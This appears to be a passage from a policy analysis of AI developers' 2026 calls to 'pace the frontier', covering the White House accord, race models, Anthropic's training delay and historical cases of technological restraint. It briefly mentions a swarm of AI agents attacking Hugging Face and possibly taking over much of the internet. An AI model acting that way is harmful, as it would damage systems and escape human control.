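By early September, senior researchers at the leading companies were warning publicly about the race between them. On September 6, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to the race. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within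 a decade above 10 percent. Curi and colleagues also quote the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who ruled out a pause the same day "because the Chinese won't pause".

On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to slow down. Amodei argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack had also persuaded him that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about alignment, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

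Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which makes its progress easier to see but no slower. The race model predicts this reluctance to slow down unilaterally. The first step could still matter, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, joint pacing can be an equilibrium only if developers find out soon enough when a rival speeds up.

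Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours, Martin says in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Martin thinks the companies saw themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. Shares in AI companies fell that week. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, although OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety concerns would delay his company's offering.

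Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that President Trump repeated that he would not slow AI and wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Besides the rivalry with China, the government had an economic reason to avoid a slowdown. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI equipment and data centres could reach 2.5 percent of US output in 2027.

On September 29, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord did not limit how fast anyone could develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating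 ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also backed building more data centres at the same time, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

Nvidia's signature suggests that the accord restricted little. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry and would lose business if developers slowed down, so it had no reason to sign an agreement it expected to slow them. Gan likewise concluded that audits would not remove the reward for speed.

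A model of the companies alone would have predicted that in September they would ask for a common limit while refusing to go first. But it would not have predicted that they would fail to get one, because that depended on the government, which was racing China and had its own reasons to want speed.

### Danger or competition

The writer Cory Doctorow gives a less flattering explanation for the executives' agreement in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products* (2026), arguing that they fear one another. Customers can easily switch chatbots, so each company must keep paying for better models to keep them. The companies could escape this pressure only by making a deal not to compete. Antitrust law forbids such a deal, and it would also help Chinese developers, whose open-weight models Doctorow estimates are only four months behind. A warning about superintelligence might persuade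 the government to permit the deal.

Developers could gain by agreeing to cut research spending even if AI were harmless. Suppose two developers each spend $20 billion a year on research only to stop customers from leaving for the other. If both cut this to $10 billion, neither loses customers and each saves $10 billion a year. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, which partly supports Doctorow's argument.

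However, the example assumes that better models only move customers from one company to another. If better models also attract new customers, a joint slowdown costs the companies revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, which is hard to explain by switching alone. Doctorow also believes the companies lose money on every new customer, but in the second quarter of 2026, all of Anthropic's compute, including for research, cost 48 cents for every dollar of revenue.

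The companies' specific proposals are more informative than their warnings. Companies trying to form a cartel should want protection from lawsuits and a single weak regulator. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, instead argues that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points, although he considers Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate. Amodei also supports tighter controls on chip exports to China, which fits either explanation because it would slow a dangerous race and also weaken a competitor.

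An executive may sincerely fear AI and also notice that a common limit would save money, but the two motives would lead companies to accept different limits. A cartel would mainly want to restrict new products and cheap rivals, while developers worried about losing control would restrict what AI does inside their own laboratories, where customers never see it.

### Whether anyone has slowed down

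Published measurements can't yet show whether the September statements changed the pace. METR's assessment of Anthropic covers the period up to October 2026, so it mostly reflects work done before Amodei's call. As Mowshowitz summarises it, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models were still improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research, but developers had probably begun work on many of those models before September.

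The clearest sign of restraint came on November 30, when Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve later ones. The company had already postponed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general releases of new ones.

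Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted one only a sixth to a quarter as long. The race model explains the gap well, because Anthropic would keep its position if every developer had to wait, but might lose it by waiting that long alone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the only safe choice is to stop.

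A wait slows research by less than its full length, because researchers can go on using the previous model. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, the time lost is

wait × (1 − 1 ÷ s)

For example, if the new model would double researchers' speed, those who wait 14 days for it spend that time on work they could have done in seven.

| Speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
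|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old speed | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

Häggström considers a takeoff that lasts six more generations of Claude. If each generation doubled the speed of research, six waits of 14 days would delay the end of the takeoff by about six weeks, and six waits of 90 days would delay it by about nine months. The delay from the 90-day waits would be even longer if Anthropic finished models less than 90 days apart, because its researchers would then be more than one model behind. A waiting period therefore slows research only a little today, but slows it more as models get better at research.

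The postponed training run is a larger sacrifice. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", given how close the leading companies are. In Gan's race model, a month's delay reduces a developer's expected payoff by about 2.75 percent, so six weeks would reduce it by about 4 percent. Anthropic can recover some of the time. If its compute doubles every six months, a run that starts six weeks late can use about 17 percent more compute.

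Amodei says the delay was voluntary and did not follow a security incident. He says it let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. A profit-seeking company would also want to fix those problems, since a rival that stole its models could erase its lead. A compute shortage could also explain the delay. Anthropic was paying high prices for short-term access to chips in the third quarter, and starting later might have eased the shortage, although no public evidence confirms this.

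Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement, and Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, but a company that could slow down slightly without its share price falling would face less pressure to race than Martin and Mills suggest.

At least one developer, Anthropic, has postponed some work, and it says it did so for safety. It is not known whether the industry as a whole has slowed. The heads of Google and xAI endorsed pacing without giving anything up, so their endorsements should not count as evidence of a slowdown until one of them announces a delay with dates. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before Anthropic announced its postponement, so the release is little evidence of how OpenAI reacted to it.

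### Profitable technologies that people held back

Many people in the industry assume that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually build it. Martin calls this "collective fatalism" and thinks it is why executives talk about pacing AI development rather than pausing it. If the assumption is right, developers can affect when powerful AI arrives but not whether it does.

Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, challenged this assumption in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She listed technologies that people had slowed or abandoned even though somebody stood to gain from them, including human cloning, nuclear power, geoengineering and several kinds of medical research.

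One of her examples is vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills roughly half a million people a year. The US Food and Drug Administration banned material from the bacterium in vaccines in 1979, after some children in a small 1960s trial developed rheumatic fever. The ban lasted until the mid-2000s, and work on such vaccines slowed for decades, although other countries were free to continue. But companies did not quickly produce a vaccine once the ban ended. The science was difficult and most victims lived in poor countries, so weak incentives probably explain part of the delay.

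Genetic engineering is closer to what Amodei proposes. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions in February 1975. The US government issued guidelines the next year, and by 1978 scientists had used the method to make human insulin. The pause was short and did not stop the profitable technology from being built. Unlike AI companies, the biologists were a small community that relied on public grants, and they did not have to pay for billions of dollars' worth of chips that would sit unused during a pause.

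A country can hold back even when it cannot trust its rival, as the United States did with biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme. However, the United States had nuclear weapons and gave up little military strength, and Grace acknowledged that biological weapons may not be very useful. American officials who think AI will decide the balance of power would find it much harder to hold back.

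In all three cases, the incentive to continue was weaker than it is in AI, where a single company has annualised revenue of about $80 billion. But AI developers have a reason for caution that vaccine companies lacked, because a catastrophe could kill the developers too. Each case also involved a regulator, public funder or president who could enforce restraint or withhold support. In September 2026 the White House had that power over American developers but chose not to use it.

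### How much a few cases can prove

Grace's list shows that people do not always build a profitable technology, at least not for decades. It cannot provide a probability that people will hold back from AI, because she looked for cases of restraint. Estimating that would also require counting the profitable technologies that people considered restricting but built anyway. Without that count, ten cases of restraint could be half of the total or one percent of it.

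The AI cases have a similar problem. We know about them because a company announced a decision or a journalist found out about it. A developer that notices a fault and releases the model anyway has a strong reason to keep quiet, and one that delays a model by two weeks for extra tests may never mention it. The missing cases could make developers look either more or less careful than they are.

The known cases also overlap. Five of them are Anthropic's dropped promise, OpenAI's withheld model, the White House accord, the postponed training run and the 14-day wait. Suppose, for illustration, that each is 1.6 times as likely if developers care only about profit as it is if they also value safety for its own sake. If the five cases were independent, they would favour the profit explanation by about 10 to 1 and raise its probability from 50 to 91 percent. But Anthropic and OpenAI were involved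 in nearly all of them within ten months, and the Hugging Face attack influenced several. If the five contain only as much information as two independent cases, the ratio falls to about 2.6 to 1 and the probability to 72 percent.

Greenblatt's prediction deserves extra weight because he made it before these events, but "a small amount of time" is a loose standard. A stricter version would be that no leading developer will unilaterally delay its research by more than three months before the end of 2027. Anthropic could soon test this prediction, since Amodei has promised to postpone training again if the company is not satisfied with its safety and security work by January.
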